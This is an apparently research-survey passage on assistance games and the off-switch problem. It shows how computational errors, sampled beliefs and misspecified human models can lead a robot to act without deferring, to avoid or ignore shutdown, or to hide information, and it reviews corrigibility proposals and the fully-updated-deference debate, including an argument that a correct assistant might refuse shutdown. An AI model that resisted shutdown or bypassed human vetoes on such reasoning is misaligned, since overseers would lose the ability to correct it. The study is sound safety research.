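Looking one question ahead is not always enough, though. Suppose a robot must open one bottle of wine if the human and her guest want the same colour, and two if they don't. Each is equally likely to want red or white. The right choice earns +1, the wrong one −1, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. Rewards and penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. Asking only the human leaves the chance that they agree at 50%, so a planner that looks one question ahead finds no benefit to offset the penalty and guesses instead, for an expected reward of 0. Asking both people before opening the wine gives −0.1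 − 0.095 + 0.9025, or about 0.71.

A planner that considered every pair of questions would find this plan, but with the same 20 questions it would need 500,000 evaluations instead of 5,000. The tree search that Laidlaw and colleagues trained for AssistanceZero can look several steps ahead with less computation by concentrating on promising actions. The assistant couldn't ask questions in their building game, so their results don't show whether such a search would learn to ask a question whose answer becomes useful only after another question is answered.

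## How errors in computation affect deference

An assistant that skips a useful question misses a chance to learn. If it also acts without letting the human stop it, it may do something that can't be undone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved for the off-switch game that the incentive to defer, Δ, is never negative when the human is rational, but they assumed that the robot computes every expected value exactly. If its computation is only approximate, even a robot with the right model of the human and of the possible outcomes may be too confident in its belief, leave a possible harm out of that belief, or misjudge what each option is worth. The calculations below for these three cases follow from the definition of Δ and are not published results.

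In the earlier example, an action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and Δ is 1.8.

### A belief that is too confident

If the robot would otherwise act, Δ is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents, which here is 6 times the probability of the bad outcome. So Δ shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of the good outcome.

| Computed belief in the good outcome | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
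|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 14% |
| 0.98 | 3.80 | 3.92 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0% |

Δ is still positive at a belief of 0.98. The theorem holds for any belief, so a wrong belief can't make Δ negative as long as the human is rational, but it can make Δ so small that something else outweighs it. If interrupting the human has a penalty of 0.2, a robot with a computed belief of 0.98 calculates that deferring is worse than acting by 0.08, so it acts. Under the correct belief, deferring would be worth 2.6 after the penalty and acting only 1.0, so the error lowers the payoff by 1.6 on average. The last column shows the same effect for a human who sometimes gives the wrong answer. A robot with the correct belief should defer to her even if she is wrong a third of the time, but the overconfident robot stops deferring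 once she is wrong more than 3% of the time.

Counting the same evidence more than once can produce this kind of overconfidence. Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the action would be welcome, and raises the probability to 0.7 when it sees the human chop an onion. She then chops three more, which she would have done whether or not the action would be welcome, so the correct probability is still 0.7. A program that saves computation by treating each onion as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 four times and gets 0.967. Δ is then 0.196, just below the penalty of 0.2.

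Errors that go in both directions also weaken deference. If the computed belief is 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, it is right on average, but Δ is 2.0 or 0.6, which averages 1.3 instead of the 1.8 that the correct belief of 0.7 gives. This happens because Δ is the smaller of the expected loss that a veto prevents and the expected gain that an approval allows. When random errors leave both amounts correct on average, the smaller one is on average no higher than it should be, and often lower.

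If the robot is too confident in the bad outcome, it switches itself off without asking. When it computes a probability of 0.02 for the good outcome, it estimates that deferring is worth 0.08, which is less than the penalty. The robot loses more this way, 2.6 on average, but it does no damage.

### Harms that no sample contains

Many planners store a belief as a list of sampled possibilities, because the complete list would be too long. If an action does harm with probability 0.05, the chance that none of 30 independent samples contains the harm is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. When that happens, the robot computes Δ as exactly zero and has no reason to prefer waiting. Any penalty for interrupting the human, or any chance that she will make a mistake, is then enough to make it act.

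The robot can also go wrong when the harm appears in the list. With the same rewards of +4 and −6, the correct Δ is 0.3, and each harmful sample among the 30 adds 0.2 to the computed value. If interrupting has a penalty of 0.25, the robot should defer, but it will only do so if it draws at least two harmful samples. About 55% of the time, it draws fewer than two and acts without asking.

Rare, severe harms are the hardest to sample. A loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 gives the robot a Δ of 1, which is a strong reason to wait when the action would otherwise gain 4. Yet a robot that draws 30 samples will miss this harm 97% of the time, and it would need about 4,600 samples to reduce that chance to 1%. A better method is to reserve one sample for each serious harm and weight it by its true probability, but the designer then has to know in advance which harms are serious.

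Once a possibility has no sample, its probability is zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it because zero times any likelihood is still zero. If the human then reaches for the switch, the robot can explain her action only as a mistake. In practice, programs often add new samples to avoid this, but they have to do so before the robot acts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the general problem. An agent that treats its goal as settled models human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value.

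### Values that are slightly wrong

In a long task, the value of acting includes everything that happens afterwards, and the robot has to estimate it by search or with a neural network. Suppose each estimate is within ε of the true value. In the worst case, the robot undervalues waiting by ε and overvalues acting by ε. It is therefore certain to defer only if

Δ > 2ε.

With a Δ of 1.8, the estimates may be wrong by almost 0.9. In the hotel booking whose value is uniform between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 on average and Δ is 0.5, so the estimates have to be accurate to within 0.25, or about 0.6% of that average.

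A robot with more possible actions is more likely to act when it should ask. Suppose asking is better than any action by Δ, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by ε, with equal probability. If Δ is less than 2ε, a robot with one possible action wrongly acts a quarter of the time, when it overvalues the action and undervalues asking. With 20 equally good actions, it almost certainly overvalues at least one, so it wrongly acts almost every time it undervalues asking, which is about half the time overall.

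Errors that change the computed values of acting and waiting equally cancel out. But a robot that misjudges the value of staying switched on makes a larger error about acting than about waiting, because waiting may end in a shutdown. In the running example, if the robot overvalues staying on by x, the computed value of acting rises by x and that of waiting by 0.7x. This lowers Δ by 0.3x, so an error of 6 reduces it to zero.

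Point-based value iteration, which plans from a limited set of beliefs, can need a very large set to guarantee a small enough error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, its error is at most 400 times the largest distance from a reachable belief to the nearest one in the set. If Δ is 0.1, the error has to be below 0.05, and the bound guarantees this only if every reachable belief lies within 0.000125 of a stored one. Covering all possible beliefs this closely takes about 8,000 evenly spaced points for two goals and about 43 million for three.

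This bound is loose because it assumes that the worst error recurs at every step, and the 2ε condition also assumes that the errors for acting and waiting have opposite signs. A planner with far fewer points may defer every time it should, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

In the one-round game with a rational human and no penalty, the five statistics from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* reduce to two, the expected loss and the expected gain. A planner could therefore spend most of its computing time estimating those two numbers instead of making the robot's whole belief accurate. In a game with many rounds, however, both numbers depend on everything that might happen later.

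### An assistant that doubts its own reasoning

The robot in these examples doesn't know that its calculations are wrong. If it did, it might have a further reason not to defer. Neth points out that Good's theorem on free evidence applies only if an agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If an agent that maximises expected utility has any doubt about either, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

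To see why, suppose that in the running example the human only gives advice and the robot then decides for itself. The robot expects that, with probability q, it will misinterpret the advice and do the opposite of what she recommends. The calculation is the same as for a human who errs with probability q. At a belief of 0.7, the robot prefers to act without the advice only if q is above 39%, but at 0.98 the threshold falls to 3%. However small q is, a sufficiently confident robot prefers to act without the advice.

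Better approximations would not remove this problem, because they would still leave some probability of error. Neth also cites results showing that even approximating Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general, and that exact updating is not computable with continuous quantities. A capable agent would also know that it is a physical system whose reasoning can malfunction from causes unrelated to computing time.

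A robot's doubts about its own later reasoning can give it a reason to bypass the human if her off switch only sends a message that the robot then considers. If the switch cuts the power, the robot doesn't need to interpret anything after she presses it, so those doubts give it no reason to bypass her. Neth acknowledges this distinction. A designer can therefore avoid this particular failure by making the human's decision take effect automatically.

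An automatic switch doesn't help if the robot doubts the signal. In the second hotel booking, suppose there is a small probability that the guest's answer is the opposite of what she really wants, perhaps because the microphone is noisy or she is deceiving herself. Neth calculates that if this probability is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. At 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than the 40 it expects from booking at once. If it could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would book the hotel even if she said no, because she probably wanted it to begin with and booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8.

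One objection is that an assistant with good evidence should sometimes overrule an unreliable answer. Neth accepts this if the assistant has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and this condition requires them to specify a correct prior over those preferences, which may be just as hard. An approximate assistant can also start with a reasonable prior and still reach an unreasonable belief if its program counts evidence twice or loses a hypothesis.

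Deferring almost every time may not be enough either, since a single exception could have irreversible effects. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. If the assistant is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers, it goes ahead without asking. Neth concludes that proofs of deference face a dilemma, because assumptions about the agent that are strong enough to give strong guarantees may not hold for any real system, and weakening them to cover more systems leaves very little guaranteed.

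### Making deference a separate objective

Some researchers respond by making deference a separate objective, so that it no longer depends on what the assistant believes about human preferences. Much of this work concerns corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and tests it in simulations. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes environments with forces strong enough to break the layer.

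*Corrigibility Transformation* modifies the goal instead. According to a post on the method, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, the AI can reject any update without penalty, as if the shutdown button were labelled "Please Shut Down". The method can therefore define how much reward each action would earn if the AI rejected all updates, and it builds the new goal from predictions of that reward. An agent that evaluates its actions as though updates never took effect has nothing to gain by preventing them.

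*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human's message can include a command to switch off. It ranks the objectives using non-Archimedean utilities, so no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for a loss of a higher-ranked one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the most explicit claim that a ranking holds under approximation. In its model, the assistant may act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for approval. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The illustrative weights below meet the paper's conditions if the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and any side effect incurs the full penalty of 1.

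| Score | How the assistant earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 9 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | 6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing what other goals remain achievable, compared with doing nothing | 4 |
| Task | The ordinary reward | 1 |

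Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 9 = 18 on deference. It loses at most 10 on truthfulness, 4 on low impact and 2 on the task, or 16 in total. Waiting is therefore always better by at least 2, so every optimal policy waits whenever it can. Similar comparisons show that an optimal assistant never lies, with a margin of 4, and never causes an avoidable side effect, with a margin of 2.

These margins play the same role as Δ in the off-switch game, but they don't shrink as the assistant becomes more confident. The margin for waiting stays at 2 when the assistant assigns probability 0.98 to the good outcome, and even when its belief contains no harmful samples. It doesn't depend on the human's reliability either. Only errors in the scores or in the planning can make the assistant act without approval.

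### How much error the ranking tolerates

Nayebi's theorem for a single round limits the probability of a failure, meaning that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three margins,

Pr(failure) ≤ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model).

The model error ε_model is the largest difference, over all possible histories, between the learned total score and the true one. The planning error ε_plan is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best policy. With the illustrative weights, the sum in the first bracket is 1.25, so keeping the bound on failure at 1% requires a combined error of at most 0.008. The total score can range from −25 to 15, so the largest allowed error is 1/5,000 of that range.

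Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. The theorem needs a limit on the error of the learned scores in every history, but the abstract describes them as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. A neural network could be very accurate on average and still give deference a badly wrong score in a situation that its training data did not cover. The planning error is measured by the true scores, so assuming that it is small already assumes that mistakes in the learned scores have not made the plan much worse.

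The theorem for several rounds is much harder to satisfy. An unsafe action now might improve the assistant's scores in every later round, so each margin has to exceed

2Bγ/(1 − γ),

where B is the sum of the weights, 25 in the illustration. With those weights, γ would have to be below 0.04. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the best case. However, the first three weights each have to be larger than the fourth, so B is more than four times the fourth weight, while the margin for side effects is less than one times that weight. The condition can then hold only if γ is below 1/9. Laidlaw and colleagues used 0.95 in their building game.

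For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards (reward clipping). The paper doesn't work out how clipping would affect the margins, even though the safety scores are part of the rewards. The bound on failure also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round. If γ is below 1/9, the bound over five rounds is more than 7,000 times as large as over one, and the errors have to be smaller by the same factor.

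Two further parts of the theorem guarantee little in practice. One limits the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but over ten rounds it still allows a 98.8% probability that the loss exceeds 0.5. The other guarantees that the human does at least as well as if the assistant had shut down immediately. As Nayebi defines the terms, this guarantee holds only if the task reward is at its maximum even in the worst safe round and there is no error.

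Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program and misbehaves exactly when it finishes. Deciding whether this agent ever misbehaves would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. The result matters when an attacker may have replaced the assistant's values. It doesn't affect the earlier theorems, which assume that the five scores are in place.

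Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is easier, and Nayebi gives a randomised test that runs in polynomial time. The test simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. The stated aim is to find out whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, but an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs would usually pass. The test can easily miss a rare harm, as can beliefs stored as samples.

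The paper contains no experiments. The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable" and suggests ways to measure each score in a language model. For deference, it proposes the probability that the model assigns to ending its output. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and that learning the scores well remains to be done.

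### What the assistant loses by always waiting

Nayebi's optimal assistant waits for approval before every action, however little the answer is worth. Suppose a robot takes 100 routine actions, each with a 0.999 chance of being worth +4 and a 0.001 chance of being worth −6. If each request has a penalty of 0.2, asking every time loses 20 to prevent an expected loss of 0.6, so a robot that planned exactly would not ask about any of them.

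The assistant also has to wait for people who make poor decisions, such as the toddler in the self-driving car or someone who answers at random. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can do better than one that follows their literal orders.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent. In one example, an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible assistant does harm every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human refuses whenever shutdown is the better option given what she knows. This assumption is less likely to hold when a person has to approve 100 routine actions, because she may stop reading the requests.

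A fixed bonus for waiting would be a milder remedy. If interrupting the human has a penalty c and the value estimates are accurate to within ε, a bonus slightly larger than c + 2ε makes the robot defer to a rational human every time, because Δ is never negative. A smaller bonus would leave the robot some room for judgement. However, if the rewards in a task become ten times as large, the estimation errors may too, and the bonus would then have to grow with them.

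*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) found a similar problem in trained neural networks. In its simulation, a network in the role of a child earns its own reward and a second reward for caring for its mother, who supervises it. The child can also switch her off, which stops her from interrupting its reward. By the paper's calculation, switching her off becomes worthwhile when the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times the child's own reward.

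When the child's own reward was set to 6, all five networks in each STOP training condition frequently switched the mother off. In the conditions that used correction, the probability of this rounded to zero. The paper concludes that protecting the supervisor would require the reward for care to increase with the child's own reward. This experiment tests competing rewards, not errors in solving an assistance game. Malik and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues tested their solvers in games with no off switch, so those results do not show how often an approximate solver would bypass one.

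A designer could reduce interruptions by requiring approval only for actions that might do serious harm. Someone would then have to list those actions, or the assistant would have to recognise them. In Nayebi's framework, the assistant computes the low-impact score from its own belief about the state of the world. If that belief consists of 30 samples and none contains the harm, the assistant would classify the action as safe and carry it out without asking.

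## Simplified models of the human and of the possible goals

More samples or a deeper search would shrink the computing errors described so far. An assistant can also go wrong because its designer left something out to make the game solvable, such as a goal the human might have or a way people really behave. More computation does not remove this kind of error, because even an exact solution of the simplified game contains it.

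### What solvers leave out

Every solver needs a set of possible goals, and most become much slower as the set grows. In the 2016 reduction, each extra goal multiplies the number of joint actions.

A solver also needs a model of the human. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes the two usual choices, a human who always picks the best action and one who follows the Boltzmann model. In their simplest form, both models depend only on the current state and the goal. Modeling a person who gets tired or forgets things requires extra hidden variables. If her mood could take five values and change at every step, there would be five times as many hidden states, and methods that rely on a constant hidden variable would no longer apply.

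A very large set of goals can still leave out what the person wants. AssistanceZero had 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but each was a house to build. None represented a person's wish to build the left wall herself or to have the assistant stop. AssistanceZero's performance also depended on which of eight human models the researchers trained it with.

### How a belief settles on the wrong goal

Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of what the human did, so it can't raise a probability of zero. The robot can therefore never learn a goal that the designer left out of Θ. The probabilities of the goals in Θ must still add up to one, so the robot assigns all its probability to those goals instead.

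Suppose the robot assumes the human wants either soup or salad, with even odds. In its model of her, each move is chopping an onion with probability 80% if she wants soup and 20% if she wants salad, and otherwise washing a leaf. She actually wants a stir-fry, and her first ten moves are chopping seven onions and washing three leaves. Each onion multiplies the odds of soup by four and each leaf divides them by four, so the odds are now 4⁴, or 256, to 1. After 20 moves in the same proportions, they are 65,536 to 1. In general, if her moves are independent, the robot's belief settles on the goal whose predicted behaviour has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from her real behaviour.

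The same thing happens if she wants salad, which is in the set, but likes so much onion in it that she chops onions in 70% of her moves. This time the human model is wrong instead of the set of goals. In both cases the robot applies Bayes' rule correctly. If acting on the belief that she wants soup is worth +4 when the belief is right and −6 when it is wrong, the incentive to defer, Δ, is about 0.02 after ten moves and less than 0.0001 after 20.

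The robot could check whether any of the goals it considers possible explains her behaviour well, but ten moves provide little evidence. Her sequence of moves is only about 1.3 times as likely under her true habits as under the robot's model of someone making soup.

### Options the human never had

A human model also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

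They tested such mistakes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A simulated human demonstrated the best path among her options, and the robot inferred how she felt about lava and time spent on the grid. For each kind of mistake, they drew six random pairs of option sets per grid. Regret is the reward lost relative to a robot that knew her real options, so it is negative when a mistake helps.

| Options the robot assumes she had | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
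|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Both sets | 0.04 |
| All of them and others | Both sets | −0.04 |
| Some of them and others | Both sets | −0.001 |
| All of them and others | Only the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Some of them and others | Only the robot's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot often chose an equally good path anyway. The mean in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, the worst being 24.7. In an example of this kind, the human has only two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad path but believes she could have taken several shorter ones with less lava. Her choice is the worst of the paths it thinks she had, so it infers that she likes lava and long walks, when in fact she dislikes both.

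In a fifth grid, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal square, while the robot thought she might also have stayed away from it to avoid the lava. This mistake produced a regret of 0.666, but it made the robot less confident than it should have been, so a wrong human model doesn't always cause overconfidence.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. They acknowledge that random option sets do not model people realistically.

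They did not test their suggestion with an off switch, where it could be dangerous. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is good with probability 0.7 and expects that, if the plan is bad, the human has a 90% chance of stopping it at each step. She has left the room, but the robot assumes she could have pressed the switch. After one step without an objection, the robot's probability that the plan is good rises to 0.96, and after two it exceeds 0.99.

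### A sign error and a shutdown button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the reward function contains a mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot decides. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

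The faulty robot always takes the risky action, since it thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54. No recommendation can change this, because a recommendation is only evidence about θ. The robot is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the expected reward. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human recommends.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, with shutting down worth 0 to the human, and tries several ways to make it work.

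| Design | What the faulty robot does if she wants it off | Can she expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | No |
| The program forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Forced, but it can avoid the button | Avoids it | No |
| Forced, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the fault | No, exactly 0 |
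| Forced, with shutdown rewarded like carrying on; avoiding the button has a small penalty | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but avoiding it earns a small reward | Avoids it | No |

The human gets 0.9 by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. A robot without the fault then earns 1, and a faulty one earns 0.

In the third design, the robot avoids the button because it thinks the human would press it only by mistake. The last two designs use utility indifference, which gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. This works only if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the robot than not avoiding it, because the theory doesn't determine which the robot will choose if the two are equal.

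Carey compares these results with four conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The first design violates the condition that the robot should have an incentive to obey the button. The two designs in which the robot avoids the button violate the condition that it should not try to prevent a shutdown. If the robot avoids the button by building a successor without one, they also violate the condition that any agents it creates should obey the button. The large reward violates the remaining condition, that the robot should have no incentive to shut itself down.

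The original theorem on deference assumes that the robot's belief about the value of its actions is correct, and all these games violate that assumption. Carey argues that guaranteeing a correct belief would require making the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Practical systems will therefore use approximations, any of which may contain an error that the button was supposed to guard against. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and a design that gives the robot no reason to remove the module, but does not construct either.

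The examples prove that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. If only 1% of robots were faulty, the human could expect about 1.2 even without a button, but a faulty robot would still behave just as badly.

### When "off" answers only one question

Even a robot with the correct rewards can ignore a shutdown order if its model gives the human too few ways to reply. Suppose the off-switch game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, a and b. Each round, the robot may propose one of them, and the human can only approve it or order a shutdown. Action a is worth −1 each time and b is worth +1, but the robot doesn't know this.

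It proposes a, and she orders it to shut down. It correctly infers that a is not worth doing, but it has learned nothing about b. If it thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on and proposing b next has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0, so it stays on.

The problem disappears if she can also say "wait". She then says this when she rejects a proposal but another action would be worthwhile, so the robot can take an order to shut down as evidence that nothing it could do would help. The failure is also fairly mild, because the robot doesn't carry out the action she rejected, whereas a robot with the wrong rewards might.

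### When obedience beats inference

An assistant whose model may be wrong could instead do whatever the human orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a blindly obedient robot with one that infers the human's reward from her orders and acts on its estimate. It proves that the best inferring robot with a correct model never does worse in expectation than the obedient one. The two behave identically if the human never makes mistakes, but if she does, the inferring robot eventually learns to follow only the correct orders.

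They also ran simulations with incorrect models. In each round, the human ordered one of ten actions. Each action had ten random numerical features, and its reward was their weighted sum, with hidden weights θ. The human made Boltzmann errors, with β = 0.5 in the convention used for the cooking games. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made her past orders most probable, without a prior.

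When the robot's model included irrelevant features as well as the right ones, it obeyed more often than when it had only the right ones. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and it eventually gained as much as possible from acting on its own judgment. When its model was missing some of the right features, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed.

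A robot can mistake a sensible choice for an error if its model of a person's goals leaves out a feature that matters to her. Suppose a woman with a peanut allergy orders plain rice instead of a tastier satay. If the robot's model includes only taste, it has to conclude that she dislikes tasty food or chose badly. Extra features can make a mistake look sensible, because they give the robot more ways to explain an order as correct.

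A robot whose model has the wrong features may never follow some orders. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both others. If this action were switching off, the robot would have no reason to do it, however often the human ordered it.

The maximum likelihood estimate had two safety advantages over the optimal Bayesian method it replaced. With a suitable limit on the size of the weights, the robot always follows the human's first order if any weights could make that order best. The robot also doesn't need to know how error-prone the human is, because a wrong assumption about the error rate multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor, which doesn't change its choice. The optimal robot has neither property because it combines the human's orders with a prior. When the model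 is wrong, a robot using a method that takes less computation can therefore defer to the human more reliably than one using the exact solution.

Milli and colleagues used the first property to detect missing features. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the ordered action. If the estimates too often led to a different action, the robot treated its model as wrong and obeyed every order from then on. In the simulations, it did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

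Carey describes an error that this kind of check would miss. Suppose the robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot then predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the check, but it does the bad action every time, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the good action.

### Which mistake about teaching costs less

A designer must also decide whether the robot should expect people to teach it. Results in the cooking games were much worse when the human didn't teach. Milli and Dragan found that a literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, is the safer choice.

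In Milli and Dragan's grid experiment, the literal model fitted 89.7% of the people who were concerned only with their own score, while the teaching model fitted just 70% of those who had a learner to help. Milli and Dragan then tried a model in which a person mixes the two styles at every step. Across all the people who had a learner to help, an equal mix fitted best and was much better at predicting what they did. But mixed models did not make the robot more accurate at inferring rewards from real people.

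They prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. Their example uses nine observations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. The first model matches how often people with each goal take each action, and it gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second model does. Yet the second has a 14.8% chance of assigning the correct goal to all nine observations, compared with 12.5% for the first, because the robot's prior gives the two goals equal probability, although one is twice as common as the other. The second model's error partly offsets the error in the prior, so correcting only the human model makes the robot worse at inferring goals.

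Lazarski and Fernández Fisac disagree that the literal robot is the safer choice. In their block-building example, if a literal robot initially assigns a probability below 1/3 to the human wanting the first of two shapes, it builds the second no matter what she does and no matter how rational it assumes she is.

Suppose she wants the first shape 25% of the time. The robots then build the right shape this often:

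| Robot | She acts as if alone | She signals her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Expects signals | 62.5% | 100% |

These figures, which follow from the rules of the example, agree with Milli and Dragan's theorem. The robot that expects signals does worst when she doesn't send any. But the literal robot's failures all affect the same wish, and she can't prevent them. With the robot that expects signals, she can get either shape once she knows the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this control matters even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. They calculated what the robots would do, but did not test whether people discover the convention. Milli and Dragan's results show that many people don't behave as the teaching model predicts.

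### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain, but it becomes less so as it learns. The page *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong describes this as an obstacle to making an AI corrigible through uncertainty about its goal. The designers hope that the AI will accept shutdown because people know more about its true goal than it does, but it would do even better to learn that goal by observing them. Once it had "fully updated" on what it could learn, it would have no further reason to defer.

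A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, calls learning what people want the easy step, because even an AI with the wrong goals would find this knowledge useful. The harder step is ensuring that the AI is trying to learn what people really want.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a dispute over this objection between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It describes a hypothetical AI that people have supposedly programmed to serve their preferences, but which plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is.

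In an assistance game, this AI's Θ would contain only colours. It might ask people many questions about colour and respect their answers. But every goal it considered would value paperclips, so it would have no reason to let anyone stop production, even before it had learned anything. If it believed that people sometimes made mistakes, Δ would be negative. More evidence about colours would make it more willing to begin production. The objection is therefore strongest when the true goal is missing from Θ, because learning then leaves the error in place while removing the uncertainty that held the AI back.

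Rohin Shah, who described the pie-baking robot, replies that assistance games are a mathematical description of what people want from an AI, not instructions for building one. On this view, an assistant that has learned the right goal may be right to refuse to shut down, just as parents wouldn't serve an enraged toddler by dying because the child wished them dead.

Shah also sees nothing wrong with an assistant that ends up with a fixed goal, as long as the goal is right. People fear fixed goals because they expect designers to get them wrong, but a correctly specified assistant would take enormous care before it settled on one. If it had a billion years to act, using 1,000 of them to learn would lose only a millionth of the value. That would be worthwhile even to gain a single bit of information, if the information had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

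Shah concedes that nobody knows how to specify the goals and the human model correctly, and that a small error might still lead to catastrophe. But he doubts that small errors would make an assistant think murder was acceptable, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Critics answer that everyday behaviour says little about how people would rank very different futures. Shah replies that people can also tell the assistant what they want, although it can't trust everything they say. He agrees that there is less room for error if people can't switch the assistant off.

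Shah doesn't work on these methods, partly because they need explicit probabilities over very large sets of goals, and there are no good techniques for this. He also thinks they fit poorly with deep learning. Training selects a program by how it behaves on the training inputs, and many programs that behave well on them may not represent uncertainty about human goals at all.

Neither side claims that a perfectly specified assistant should always obey. In practice, however, an assistant that refuses because it is right may look just like one that refuses because of a sign error, and both are confident in their calculations. Suppose a justified refusal gains 4 and a mistaken one loses 50. A switch that overrides the assistant is then worth having if more than about 7% of refusals are mistaken. The assistant can't reliably estimate that percentage from its own beliefs, because a faulty assistant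 would base the estimate on the same faulty model.

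## When the assistant also has private information

In the games that earlier solvers handled, the human can see everything the assistant sees. Real assistants often see more than their users. A chatbot may read twenty web pages and return a one-paragraph summary, and a coding assistant may see error messages in a terminal that the user never opens. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player may observe things the other does not. The players still share one reward, but an optimal pair of policies is much harder to find, and under such a pair the assistant may bypass the human or hide information from her.

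### Two private histories

The 2016 reduction to a small POMDP assumes that the human's goal is the only private information. If the robot also gets a private reading at every step, the coordinator has to give it a table with an action for every sequence of readings it may have seen, instead of a single action. With two possible readings and two robot actions, the number of possible tables after 20 steps has more than 315,000 digits.

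The players also can no longer both use the robot's belief as a summary, because the human has not seen the robot's readings and cannot work out what it believes. If she has private observations of the world too, the robot cannot work out what she believes about it. In general, each player's policy has to depend on that player's whole history.

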